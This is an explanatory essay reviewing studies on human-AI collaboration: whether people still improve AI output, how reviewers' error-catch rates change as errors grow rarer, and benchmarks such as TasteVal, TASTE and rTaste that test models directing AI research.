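Each year of model progress cut the time people spent per task by about 8%, or roughly two minutes on a 25-minute task. A newer model also saved a lot of time on METR's fixed research task, but neither result shows whether people still improved the work.

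Holzner and colleagues found a related pattern in creative tasks. Compared with people working alone, those with GPT-3.5 gained 0.59, while those with GPT-4 gained only 0.09, which wasn't significant. GPT-4 was more creative than GPT-3.5 when each worked alone, so people may have failed to carry its advantage into their own work. However, the results for the two models come from different studies, with different tasks and participants, so this is much weaker evidence than Merali's. The near-tie between PaperClaw's steered and autonomous papers also fits the pattern, but that comparison included only one paper of each kind.

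### When the people improve

Relative skill can also change because people get better at a task. Berger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the negative average from 2024 comes from too little attention to human learning. If so, people who have had time to learn when the AI tends to be wrong might do better than the averages suggest.

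Practice at a task doesn't guarantee that people will work better with AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether statements were true. Their accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first round of experiments to 82.7% in the third. By then, AI assistance no longer helped them, and some forms may have been counterproductive.

A simple rule still did better than either the model or the raters alone, reaching 90.3%. It used the model's confidence to decide whether to accept the model's verdict or the raters', so the raters didn't have to judge when to trust the model. The rule depends on the model being less confident when it's wrong, which a company would have to check for its own tasks.

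### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Some argue that people should review less as models get stronger because there is less to correct. Others argue that careful review matters as much as ever because the remaining errors are harder to notice. These views can both be true, since the first is about how many errors the model makes and the second is about what share of them the reviewer catches.

Suppose a review takes 25 minutes and the reviewer catches 70% of serious errors. If a fifth of the drafts contain a serious error, the reviewer needs about three hours of reviewing for each error caught. If a better model lowers that share to 2%, the time per error caught rises to about 30 hours. If the reviewer also becomes less alert and catches only a third of the errors, as physicians did with faulty replies to patients, the time rises to more than 60 hours.

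Even with the less alert reviewer, about 1.3% of the new model's drafts would go out with a serious error, compared with 6% of the old model's. The reviewer now contributes much less to the quality of the output. Spending 60 hours per error could be reasonable if the error is a fatal drug dose, but not if it is a misspelled street name.

Better writing may make reviewers less thorough. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited abstracts less when they found them easier to read. Editing less is sensible if the goal is to improve the style, but a readable abstract can still contain false claims.

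*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models were worse at noticing a missing premise in step-by-step reasoning than a contradiction or an invention. A model found 31% of the omissions when told generally to look for errors, and 79% when given a list of the kinds of error to look for, with the same rate of false alarms. The experiment didn't test whether such a list helps people as much, but that would be easy to test.

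*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research systems up to June 2026, argues that more automation can hide failures instead of removing them. It favors keeping people in charge of judgment and interpretation. Epoch AI's grading supports part of this, since even the newest models made mistakes that needed more than a quick correction.

None of these studies measured how the same reviewers' catch rate changes as errors become rarer. Researchers could plant the same faults in 20% of one group's drafts and 2% of another's, then compare the share each group caught.

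### Models that choose the experiments

Even if models leave less to correct, people might still be useful for deciding what to do. Human direction helped in several of the earlier experiments, and GPT-5 directed the drawing of animals poorly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether newer models can direct AI research.

They created eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results, but wrote no code. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran every experiment, so a model couldn't win just by being a better programmer. The agent didn't know whether a human or a model had requested each experiment.

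The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand and wasn't allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. Experts and models both had 40 hours of computing time on one processor.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time experts and models needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

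For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model's average result with the best of at least two expert attempts. This baseline favored the experts, since a typical expert would have done worse.

The tasks also suited models because they had a clear score that the experimenter could check quickly, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert level. The experts had the score, so they might have slowed down without it too.

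The best experts first measured how much the results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. A person could add the experts' rule to the instructions once, without supervising each experiment.

TasteVal shows that a model can take over directing experiments on some well-defined tasks. But it assigned the problem, so it didn't test who is better at choosing one worth solving. It also had no arm in which an expert and Opus 5.5 worked together, so it doesn't show whether an expert could still improve the model's choices.

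Models have done worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. But the test treats the researchers' preference as the right answer, so a model with better judgment than theirs would also lose points.

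*rTaste* (2026) gets around this by running the proposed experiments. Each of six models proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted their outcomes, and a separate agent then tried to run them all. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the ideas that were not obvious and that went beyond the starting paper. On average, proposals were not measurably better when a model worked as a whole research team instead of a single researcher.
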